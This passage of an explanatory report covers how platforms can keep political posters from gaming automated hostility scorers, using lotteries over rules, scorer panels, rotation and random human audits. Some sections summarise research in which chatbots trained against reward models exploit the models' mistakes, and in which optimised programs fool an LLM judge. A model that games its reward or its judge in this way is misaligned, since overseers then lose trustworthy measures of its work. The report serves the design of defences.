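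Randomness also isn't always needed for accuracy. In another example from Braverman and Garg, people have scores from 1 to 100, those at 50 or above are qualified, and faking three points takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. A fixed pass mark of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because someone at 49 gains nothing by faking three points. Randomness can improve accuracy when the pass mark can't be raised like this. A feed often can't make its threshold much stricter, because the hostility score has a minimum and a well-disguised post may already be close to it.

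But with the fixed pass mark of 52, qualified people at 50 and 51 have to fake a point or two to get in. Braverman and Garg subtract the effort that qualified people waste in this way from a rule's accuracy. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about the effort gaming takes, some rule that gives nobody a reason to game does at least as well on this measure as any other rule. That rule may have to be random, with the chance of acceptance rising gradually with the score. Their proofs cover only a single feature, such as one test score, whereas a post has many.

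A feed can get the same benefit more simply, because a platform can show a post to fewer people, whereas a loan applicant either gets the loan or doesn't. If the platform halves the reach of every openly hostile post, a disguise again gains $5 and costs $5, assuming that a post's value is proportional to its reach. Users see the same amount of hostile material on average as they would with the lottery, and similar posts get similar treatment. This is close to Frankel and Kartik's recommendation to give a manipulable score less weight.

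In both versions, the platform has trouble committing to its rule. Once authors stop disguising their posts, the platform can see exactly which ones are hostile and will be tempted to demote them all. If authors expect this, they go back to disguising them. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness. They suggest limiting the information the decision-maker receives, because it is easier to stick to a noisy score than to ignore a precise one. A platform might, for instance, give its ranking team only a coarse hostility score, much as Ball's measurement team withholds the separate indicators. In some of Braverman and Garg's examples, added noise also evens out accuracy between groups that differ in how hard they find it to game the score.

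#### Choosing between several scoring rules

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to any number of features. The platform publishes several classifiers and the probability of using each one, then makes a fresh draw for every decision. Producers again care only about the average outcome, so a fresh draw for each post doesn't undermine the deterrent. (The platform would still have to stop people from reposting the same text. If a hostile post escapes demotion half the time, at least one of five copies will escape 97% of the time.)

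The best random rule can never be worse than the best fixed one, because the platform is free to put all the probability on a single classifier. Geary and Gouk claim that it is strictly better under two conditions:

1. Even the best fixed classifier makes some mistakes once people game it.
2. At least two classifiers are equally good, and the best way to game one is never the best way to game the other.

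The second condition means that the classifiers share no weakness. Two prompts that both penalise name-calling probably wouldn't meet it, but a text rating and a panel of opposed raters might.

However, the proof assumes that people's best response to a classifier is also the worst case for whoever runs it. That is reasonable if only people who write hostile posts make edits, but it can fail if mild posts also need an edit to pass. Suppose that 90 of 100 posts are mild and 10 are hostile, that each of two rules requires a different edit, and that each writer can make only one edit. Under a single known rule, everyone makes the right edit and all the posts pass, so the platform makes 10 mistakes. If the platform flips a coin between the rules for each post, writers have to guess which edit to make, and about half the posts fail. The platform then wrongly demotes about 45 mild posts and wrongly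 passes about 5 hostile ones, making about 50 mistakes. Both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold in this example, yet no mixture of the two rules produces fewer mistakes than a single known rule.

Secrecy can do similar harm. Geary and Gouk cite earlier research showing that hiding a classifier can considerably reduce its accuracy when people have to estimate it from its past decisions. The Kenya study found the opposite, possibly because participants there didn't have to do anything to be classified correctly, so a wrong guess mostly wasted an attempt at gaming. Before hiding or randomising anything, a platform should check how many honest producers rely on knowing the rule.

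### Publishing the rules and hiding the draw

People could reasonably object that a lottery treats them unfairly. If two authors publish the same post on the same day and the platform demotes only one copy, it can't point to any difference between the posts to justify this. Braverman and Garg note that the law may rule out lotteries in some settings by requiring that applicants with identical features get identical outcomes.

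Inspectors face the same objection. *What Might Be Required for Inspections to Be Considered Fair?*, a comment on health inspections in Kenya, argues that organisations should know beforehand what criteria inspectors might apply, and that inspectors should treat similar cases similarly. But it also argues that inspectors should be free to choose a theme for each visit, because always using the same indicators encourages organisations to boost them just before an inspection.

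By this standard, drawing one scoring rule for all producers each month is much easier to defend than drawing one for each post. Everyone can read the list of possible rules in advance, and two identical posts in the same month get the same score. A post might do better in March than in April, just as a student might get an easier exam paper one year than the next. The theory of balanced effort also requires each draw to cover everyone for a long period, so fairness and deterrence both favour this design.

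Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act also requires some openness. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

The article doesn't explicitly require platforms to publish exact numerical weights, so a platform could plausibly comply by listing the possible indicators, the probability of each set of weights, the length of each period and the reason for using a lottery, while keeping the current draw secret. Bentham's examiners would similarly have published the syllabus but not the questions. In Geary and Gouk's model, the randomness still works even though producers know all the probabilities.

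This reading is less secure when the random draw changes the weights a lot. If reader surveys are listed as a main criterion but have no weight this month, a user could argue that the explanation is misleading. A platform could avoid this by varying the weights only slightly around published values, but in the two-task example small variations have no effect on gaming. It would be safer for the platform to state in its terms that some criteria count only in some periods.

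Secrecy also makes it easier for the platform to cheat, because an employee could pick the weights that favour a particular politician and call the choice random. Ederer and colleagues find that an employer who chooses between the two pay rules after seeing the work can balance effort even better than one who tosses a coin, because the employer is more likely to reward a task that the worker has neglected. In political ranking, such discretion would be hard to distinguish from favouritism.

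A platform could instead publish an encrypted record of the draw at the start of each period and release the key at the end. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had changed the weights partway through. To show that the draw was random, the platform could base it on a public source of random numbers combined with a secret number that it had already published in encrypted form. Neither step would help producers until the period was over.

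## Does it help to use several scorers, together or in turn?

Using several scorers makes gaming harder if fooling each one requires a different edit. But language models share many mistakes, so a panel of them gives less protection than the same number of independent scorers would. Replacing the scorers periodically can delay gaming, but only while the platform has new scorers with different weaknesses.

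### Averages, worst cases and unanimous votes

In an ensemble, several scorers rate every post and the platform combines their ratings. Suppose five models rate hostility from 0 to 10, and all give a post an 8. Its author then makes an edit that leaves the post just as hostile, but every model the edit fools now gives it a 2. The table shows the combined score under four rules. The last rule adds a tenth of the variance of the five ratings as a penalty for disagreement.

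| Rule | No edit | Edit fools one model | Edit fools three | Edit fools all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst case (highest hostility rating) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Average plus penalty | 8 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 2 |

With averaging, the author benefits from each model the edit fools. The median doesn't change until the edit fools a majority, and the worst-case score doesn't change until it fools all five. But an edit that fools all five brings the score down to 2 under every rule and removes the penalty for disagreement, because the models then agree.

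Under a unanimity rule, which is the yes-or-no version of worst-case scoring, a post escapes demotion only if every scorer passes it. Suppose a tenth of all rewrites fool any given scorer. If five scorers make independent mistakes, only one rewrite in 100,000 fools them all. But if half of the rewrites that fool one scorer also fool the other four, one in 20 fools all five. A language model can write 20 versions of a post in a minute or two, although the producer would still need a way to test them, such as a private copy of a similar scorer.

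Requiring every scorer to approve a post also rejects more acceptable posts, as does requiring a pass mark on every indicator. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, measured this trade-off with 492 database queries written by six language models. The same models judged the queries in every possible committee of one to six members, and a committee accepted a query only if all its members called it correct. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more of the correct ones. Results could differ greatly between committees of the same size, depending on their members. The models had only one attempt at each query and never saw the verdicts, so the study tested how committees handle ordinary mistakes rather than gaming.

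### What happened when models optimised against an ensemble

The most direct tests of gaming against an ensemble come from 2023 research on training chatbots. Developers often train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. The chatbot is in the position of a producer, because training pushes it towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

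Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger model stood in for human judgement. In one test, the chatbot wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. The larger model rated these picks about 30% better than a single reward model's, and about 75% better when the researchers corrupted a quarter of the training labels. With corrupted labels, picking by the average score eventually led to worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Using the lowest of the five scores prevented this, as did subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed.

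Ensembles did less well when the researchers trained the chatbot on the score than when they only used the score to select among its answers. Worst-case scoring and the disagreement penalty reduced the damage, but preventing it completely also required a small penalty for drifting from the chatbot's original behaviour. With a single reward model, this drift penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance suffered. A feed has no such penalty unless changing a post takes the producer effort or money, so an ensemble probably works best where gaming already takes a lot of either.

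In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues repeated the exercise with preferences from real people and found more problems. They compared ensembles whose members shared their basic training with ensembles whose members had been trained separately from the start. For summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the summary chosen from many candidates above one from the original model.

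| Scorer used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same basic training | 87.3% |
| Five trained separately from the start | 90.0% |

Training the reward models separately helped, but every ensemble could still be gamed. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, about 50% of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries made them twice as long and copied more from the original post, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. All five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so combining their scores didn't prevent them.

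Worst-case scoring did no better than averaging overall in this study, unlike in the one by Coste and colleagues. This may be because all the reward models learned the same shortcuts from real preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that ensemble members tend to score borderline cases differently but can make the same mistake on text unlike anything in their training data, and that optimisation makes text less like that data.

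These models were small by current standards, but the lists and the extra length have a close parallel in political posts. Five models that had learned from ordinary posts that insults accompany hostility would all rate a post as less hostile if its author removed the insults and changed nothing else.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

A platform would more likely build its panel from existing language models than train five of its own. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

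*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer in over 99% of cases, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A platform might therefore buy two scorers with different names that are nearly identical.

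Shared mistakes limit how much a panel adds. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if ρ, the correlation between them, is zero, but as only about 2.2 if ρ is 0.39. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

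That correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tests, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. Changing the prompt made little difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent judges.

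In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had newer models choose the better of two answers. The table shows their results alongside Kohli's, though the tasks differ.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | .39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | .21 | 3.5 |
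| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | .56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open-weight ones | 11 | .19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors overlapped little with those of the small models, which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number. The mixed panel was not always more accurate, however. On the main dataset, the majority of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a safety dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

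Adding weaker judges can also make a panel less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

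In these studies from 2025 and 2026, nobody was trying to game a panel. A panel that is no more accurate than its best member could still be harder to game, because an edit that fools the best member may not fool the rest. But low correlation between scorers' errors on ordinary posts is weak evidence that a panel will resist gaming, because producers look for edits that work on as many scorers as possible.

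Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a few vulnerable scorers, the average correlation across the panel can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. For instance, if an edit fools three of five scorers, the other two will disagree with them more often, so the panel can look more diverse even though producers now control its majority. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find such groups and giving more weight to verdicts that have support from outside them. A platform would need trusted ratings of recently gamed posts for this, because the weakness might not show up in older ones.

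### When the search finds the judge's own mistake

A recent experiment did involve optimisation, although against one judge instead of a panel. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had one language model write short programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. Each program's score was based half on the judge's rating and half on visible tests. In each of 12 rounds, the two highest-scoring of eight programs became the starting point for the next. Separate hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

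On a task that involved merging time intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score, because its reading of the task contained the same mistake as the program. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored that high but failed the tests. When given the task to solve, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in one of three. The search produced no high-scoring but faulty programs on two easier tasks, where the first attempts were already correct.

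Gozel also tested a defence in which the judge solves the task before it sees any programs and then compares them with its own solution. This eliminated the problem on the interval task. On a task the judge couldn't solve, the defence increased the number of faulty programs that scored well from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the final programs were exactly as good as the judge's own wrong answer.

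The defence doesn't apply directly to hostility, because there is no single correct post for a judge to write. A platform should still choose judges by how well they recognise disguised hostility, and a more advanced model won't always be better at this. A panel of Opus and Haiku would probably have rejected most of the faulty programs that fooled Opus alone, but a search against the two together might have found others that fooled both.

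Scorers can also share a weakness through their prompts. Gozel examined the default judging set-ups in eight widely used software packages and used a copied typo to trace nine of them to a single prompt. Platforms that use different models with the same borrowed prompt may have less diverse scorers than they think.

As with indicators, a reader survey or a panel of opposed raters should add more protection than a sixth language model reading the same text.

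### Taking turns to reduce bias

Running five scorers on every post costs five times as much as running one. A platform could instead have the scorers take turns, with one scorer per post. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is as good as using all five on every post.

Some judges are consistently strict and others lenient. Zhu and colleagues measured each judge's strictness relative to the average of the panel. Suppose that a benchmark has n tasks and collects B ratings for each, with a new answer for every rating. Leaving aside the differences between tasks, the variance of the final score is:

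- (σβ² + σγ² + σε²) / nB if a randomly chosen judge rates each answer;
- (σβ² + σε²) / nB if the judges take turns.

Here σβ² is the variation between a model's answers to the same task, σγ² is the variation in strictness between judges, and σε² is the remaining noise. Having judges take turns removes σγ² because each judge rates the same number of answers, so differences in strictness cancel out.

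Zhu and colleagues tested this with five language models that served as both contestants and judges. With five ratings per task on a conversation benchmark, having the judges take turns reduced the variance of the scores by 27% to 40% compared with assigning them at random. They also measured how often each method's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's.

| Method, with the same number of ratings | Different model in first place |
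|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges for each answer | 27% |
| Judges take turns | 20% |

If scorers took turns on a feed, differences in their strictness would average out over many posts by the same producer, but a single post could still get the strictest scorer. Taking turns also wouldn't remove a bias that all the scorers share, such as underrating politely worded hostility.

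The study doesn't test gaming, because no contestant changed its answers in response to the scores. In the five-model example, an edit that fools one scorer would lower the post's average rating from 8 to 6.8 whether the scorers take turns or all rate every post, so taking turns gives the same protection as averaging with a fifth as many ratings. A fixed order would undermine this protection, because a producer who knew which scorer came next could tailor each post to it. The platform should assign posts to scorers at random within each cycle, or at least hide the order.

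### Secrecy and retraining

Companies commonly keep a scoring rule secret and periodically retrain it on new data, which also changes the scorer over time. If many authors have removed insults without becoming less hostile, insults predict hostility less well in the new data, and the retrained rule gives them less weight. Authors then have to work out what the new rule rewards.

This depends on new data that show which posts are really hostile. If the platform labels new posts with its old scorer, any hostile post that scorer missed enters the training data as mild, and retraining reinforces the mistake. Good feedback may also arrive late. In an earlier version of the Kenya study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight note that a platform may take years to learn that foreign actors have gamed its ranking.

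They also simulated retraining with perfect data. In the simulation, a rule predicts a desired payment from three behaviours, and the most informative behaviour is also the easiest to change. Some people can game the rule ten times as easily as others. Everyone learns each new rule and responds to it fully, and the company then retrains on all the data collected so far.

| Rule | Average squared error after people respond |
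|---|---|
| Original | 3,961 |
| After 1 retraining | 626 |
| After 2 | 8.4 |
| After 3 | 4.4 |
| After 100 | 2.1 |
| After 1,000 | 1.96 |
| Built around the costs of gaming | 1.94 |

With these settings, predicting the same payment for everyone would give an error of about 10, so the original rule and its first replacement are far worse than no rule. Three retrainings remove most of the damage, but getting close to the cost-based rule takes about a thousand, or 19 years of weekly updates.

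Retraining may also never settle on a stable rule. When the company used only data from the latest period, the rule kept alternating between a high and a low weight on the behaviour that was easiest to game. A high weight makes people game the behaviour, so the next rule gives it a low weight. People then stop gaming it, which makes it look informative again.

Björkegren and colleagues chose this example to show how badly standard methods can fail, so most real cases should be milder. Keeping the rules secret would also slow people's responses, whereas everyone in the simulation knows each rule immediately. But the simulated people never invent new tricks, and the company always learns the truth about them.

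A platform can avoid the worst rounds by starting with even a rough estimate of gaming costs. In the same simulation, a rule that assumed costs were twice their true level and ignored links between behaviours had an error of 10.8. Retraining it once reduced the error to 4.4, and a second retraining reduced it to 2.5.

### How long can six scorers last?

Rotation can also mean preparing several scorers in advance and using each for a fixed time. Suppose a platform has six, uses each for seven days, and then starts again with the first. Suppose also that producers need ten days of exposure to a scorer to learn how to game it. Three parties that each posted 400 times a month and pooled their results would need about that long, based on the numbers in the last section.

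Producers don't learn any scorer during its first turn. The first scorer returns on day 43, and producers learn it by the end of day 45, three days into its second turn, when they have had ten days of exposure to it. They learn the second scorer on day 52 and the last on day 80. When the third cycle begins on day 85, they know every scorer, so the platform has to renew the pool.

This delay disappears if the scorers share a weakness, because what producers learn from one scorer then applies to the others. By the end of day 10, they have an edit that works on every scorer in the pool.

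| Arrangement | Producers first know how to game the current scorer | Days of the first 84 on which they know |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer throughout | After day 10 | 74 |
| Six scorers, separate weaknesses | After day 45 | 24 |
| Six scorers, one shared weakness | After day 10 | 74 |

Rotating scorers doesn't make each one last longer, even if they have separate weaknesses. Each gives ten days of use before producers learn to game it, so six give 60 days whether the platform uses them in short turns or one after another. To stay ahead permanently, the platform would need a new scorer every ten days, or about 37 a year, each with a weakness that producers hadn't found. Short turns mainly give the platform more time to prepare replacements before the first scorer fails. They may also confuse producers who don't notice when an old scorer returns.

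A realistic programme might change the prompts often and add a new method of measurement occasionally, since writing 37 new prompts a year would be easy but bringing in 37 different methods would be impossible. Changing the prompts would stop edits aimed at one prompt's wording from working. Broader tricks, such as making hostility sound civil, would work for much longer, because the prompts would probably share most of their weaknesses.

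### What test-takers did to computerised exams

Rotation is best documented in computerised testing. In an adaptive test, a program chooses each question based on the test-taker's performance so far. Unless restricted, it keeps choosing the most informative questions, so a small part of the pool appears repeatedly and test-takers can pass those questions on to others.

Test designers therefore limit how often each question appears. In a method that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, the program selects a question and then decides at random whether to show it. If the program would select a question for 60% of test-takers and the limit is 20%, it shows the question only one in three times it is selected and otherwise moves on to another.

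The limit protects against individuals much better than against groups. Suppose a test has 30 questions from a pool of 150, and each question appears in 20% of tests. Twenty people take the test, remember half of their questions and share them. Each person has a 10% chance of bringing back any given question, so the group recovers 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of the pool. The next person to take the test will already know roughly 26 of the 30 questions.

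Halving the exposure limit to 10% requires a pool of 300 questions, and the same 20 people would then recover 64% of it. But 40 people would recover 87%, so the test designers have to keep enlarging the pool as more people join in.

Test-takers and test-preparation companies have pooled questions in this way. In 1994, Kaplan sent employees to take the computerised Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use for admissions, and had them memorise questions. Kaplan reported that the employees could reconstruct much of the question pool. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the exam, briefly suspended the computerised version and sued Kaplan. In 2002, it found websites in Asia where test-takers were sharing questions they remembered, and it went back to paper tests in China, Taiwan and South Korea.

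A feed differs from an exam in ways that mostly favour the producers. A trick that works on one scorer may well work on the next, whereas a remembered exam question helps only if it comes up again. A scorer in use also rates every post, so the platform can't limit a scorer's exposure to 20% without running several at once. The platform's one advantage is that producers have to infer the rule from noisy reach figures, while a test-taker can write down the question. Campaigns, consultants and software vendors can reduce that advantage by combining the results of many accounts.

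### Scores that no longer mean the same thing

Rotation makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose the average hostility score is 14 in March with one scorer and 12 in April with another. Someone comparing the two averages can't tell whether the posts have become less hostile, the new scorer is more lenient, or producers have already found a way to game it.

To separate these explanations, the platform needs both scorers to rate a common set of reference posts. If the first scorer gives them an average of 15 and the second an average of 13, the new scorer's leniency could account for the whole drop. The platform would also have to keep the reference posts secret and replace them as political language changes. Linking scores this way works only if both scorers measure the same thing, and adding two points to every April score wouldn't make a reader survey equivalent to a text rating.

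Scorers that differ more are harder to game with one edit, but their scores are also harder to compare. If the scorers were used in turn, producers would notice the differences too, because a post that did well in March might fail in April with no change in its content or the platform's stated aims.

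## Can random human audits deter gaming?

Random audits, in which people rate posts chosen at random, can deter gaming if producers lose far more by getting caught than they gain by gaming. Field experiments on road building and factory pollution show that audits can change behaviour, but that weak penalties and compromised auditors limit the effect. Social media companies already have people rate random samples of content, but they mainly use the results for platform-wide statistics.

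### Punishing a post or correcting the score

If human auditors find a post much more hostile than its automated score suggests, the platform could punish the producer. It could instead use the difference only to correct the score, which requires far fewer audits.

Suppose that a million posts have an average automated hostility score of 12, and that human raters score a random 1,000 of them on the same scale. The platform can then calculate:

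corrected average = automated average for all posts + average of (human rating − automated score) in the sample

If the human ratings are 1.5 points higher on average, the corrected average is 13.5. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, this figure is accurate to within about 0.2 points. A sample of 1,000 ratings would be about as accurate for 100 million posts, because the error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of posts.

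Correcting scores can also remove part of the reward for gaming. Suppose the sample shows that, on average, the scorer rates calmly worded posts 3 points less hostile than they are and rates abusive posts correctly. The platform could add 3 points to every calmly worded post. The author in the first section who cut a post's total from 16 to 9, mainly by removing insults, would then gain 4 points instead of 7. People who write mild posts in calm language would also be 3 points worse off, unless the platform retrained its scorer to distinguish their posts from calmly worded hostile ones. Random human ratings can supply fresh data for retraining.

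The sample has to be random because successful gaming makes a hostile post look mild. If the platform checked only posts that its scorer flagged or that users reported, it would miss many of the posts that had fooled the scorer.

### How many posts would a platform have to audit?

To deter gaming by punishment, the platform has to audit a large enough share of posts. Let g be what a producer gains by gaming a post, p the probability of an audit, and d the probability that an audit of a gamed post detects the gaming. A producer who gets caught loses g and also pays a cost F, such as reduced reach for later posts. The average profit from gaming is:

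g − pd(g + F)

Gaming stops paying when this is negative, which means that:

pd > g/(g + F)

With g = 1, F = 50 and d = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1/51, or about 2%, so the platform has to audit about 2.5% of posts. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative. The table keeps g at 1 and d at 0.8.

| Extra cost of getting caught (F) | Share of posts the platform must audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible, even at 100% |
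| 1 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 11.4% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.1% |
| 125,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

If the platform only takes back what the producer gained, it can't deter gaming unless it catches every gamed post. An audit may also come too late to take back anything, because a post can get most of its views within hours. The condition for deterrence then becomes pd > g/F. This change makes little difference when F is 50, and deterrence is still impossible when F is zero.

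A penalty on the whole account can make F very large. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the loss from getting caught has to be about 1,250 times the gain from one post. That is roughly three months' gains for a party that games 400 posts a month, so a long demotion might be enough, but it is more than three years' gains for an activist who posts once a day.

Random audits can deter gaming even when producers don't mind risk, unlike randomised weighting. If gaming loses money on average, posting more often makes the loss more certain.

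#### Sampling views instead of posts

A platform could also draw views at random and audit the posts that appeared in them. If it samples a share r of all views, a post with v views has this chance of an audit:

1 − (1 − r)ᵛ

If humans audit one randomly chosen view in a million, a post with 100,000 views has about a 9.5% chance of being audited, and one with 1,000 views has about a 0.1% chance. Popular posts, which bring the largest gains from gaming, therefore get most of the scrutiny.

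Suppose that gaming is worth $1 for every 1,000 views, with d still at 0.8. The small post gains $1 from gaming, and deterring it takes a penalty of about $1,250. The large post gains $100, and deterring it takes about $1,210. A fixed penalty of $1,250 would deter both. If the platform gave every post the same chance of an audit, the penalty for the large post would have to be 100 times the penalty for the small one. Splitting an audience of 100,000 among 100 smaller posts doesn't help the producer, because the chance that the platform audits at least one of them is still 9.5%.

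#### What the audits would cost

If rating a post takes a minute, auditing 2.5% of 100 million daily posts would take about 42,000 hours of work a day. If the platform audited only political posts from large accounts, and there were 100,000 of those a day, auditing 2.5% of them would take about 42 hours.

Thorough audits aren't always the best use of auditors' time, because deterrence depends on pd, the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that it detects gaming. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that a face-to-face tax audit in the United States costs $6,418 on average, compared with $564 for one by correspondence. A tax agency can therefore do about 11 correspondence audits for the price of one face-to-face audit. With the same penalties, the correspondence audits deter more if each is at least an eleventh as likely to detect evasion. A platform faces a similar choice between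 a quick look by one rater and a careful judgement by a panel.

### What audits changed on roads, in factories and on tax returns

Some of the clearest evidence that the threat of an audit changes behaviour comes from Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a road with public money, typically about $8,800. After the funding was awarded but before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that the government's audit agency would definitely check their project, while the rest faced the usual 4% chance.

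To find out how much money disappeared, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the villages had actually used. Surveyors also checked local prices and wages. Olken's team built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without any theft.

In villages with the usual audit rate, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit (p = .058). When smaller works such as culverts were included, the reduction was 9.1 percentage points (p = .034). One analysis of the road data gave a reduction of 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

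Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because d and F in the deterrence condition were low, even though p was 1. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and couldn't support a prosecution. The main penalty was embarrassment, because auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken's estimates suggest that they would cut missing spending there to about 6%.

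Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. The auditors didn't check who worked on the project, so hiring relatives may have replaced some of the theft. Producers could similarly move hostility from the post into a linked video if raters see only the post.

Platforms also rely on users to report bad posts, and Olken tested something similar by inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the reduction in missing money was small and not statistically significant. The invitations did reduce missing wages, perhaps because villagers had a personal interest in getting paid.

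#### Auditors who work for the people they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements. In this system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard, often by a narrow margin.

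The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

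False reports that a factory met the standard fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

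More random inspections don't always help, however. In an experiment with the same regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) doubled the inspection rate for some factories and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. According to an earlier summary of the paper, the regulator cited these factories more than twice as often but was no more likely to find extreme polluters or impose costly penalties.

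The regulator usually chose which factories to inspect, visiting half of the factories less than once a year and those it expected to pollute the most up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a model that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

A platform could therefore combine random and targeted audits. Suppose it can audit 1,000 of 100,000 posts and considers 5,000 of them suspicious, perhaps because several scorers disagree about them. If it uses 800 audits on suspicious posts, it audits 16% of those and about 0.2% of the rest. If auditing 2.5% is enough to deter gaming, as in the earlier example, this split deters it among suspicious posts but not among the others. Producers who know what looks suspicious will try to avoid it, so the platform still needs random audits to find new tricks. It also needs to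 weight the results when it estimates averages, because suspicious posts are overrepresented in the audits.

#### How long does an audit last?

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) studies people in Britain who file their own tax returns. The tax authority, HMRC, audited about 0.04% of them at random each year and another 2.8% because it suspected a problem. The paper compares more than 53,000 returns that HMRC had selected at random for audit with similar returns that it could have selected but didn't.

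After an audit, people reported more tax for at least five years, and the extra came to 1.5 times what the audit recovered. In the journal version, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60% to 65% of the revenue from audits to these changes in later reporting. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour, and they did so whether or not they were penalised.

How long the effect lasted depended on the type of income. The extra pension income people reported was still at 80% of its peak six years later, while the effect on self-employment income and dividends was close to zero after three years. Advani and colleagues conclude that audits work by giving HMRC information. Once HMRC knows someone's pension, a lower figure the next year looks suspicious, whereas a drop in self-employment income may be real.

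The results also suggest that ordinary people cheat less than the deterrence condition predicts. The maximum penalty equalled the unpaid tax, so F was at most g, and deterring someone who cared only about money would have required pd to exceed one half. The audit rate was below 3%, yet audits found underpayment in only 36% of returns. Some taxpayers are evidently honest, or worry more about an audit than the odds justify. A professional campaign that tests its posts for reach is probably more calculating than they are.

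### Why posts are harder to audit than roads

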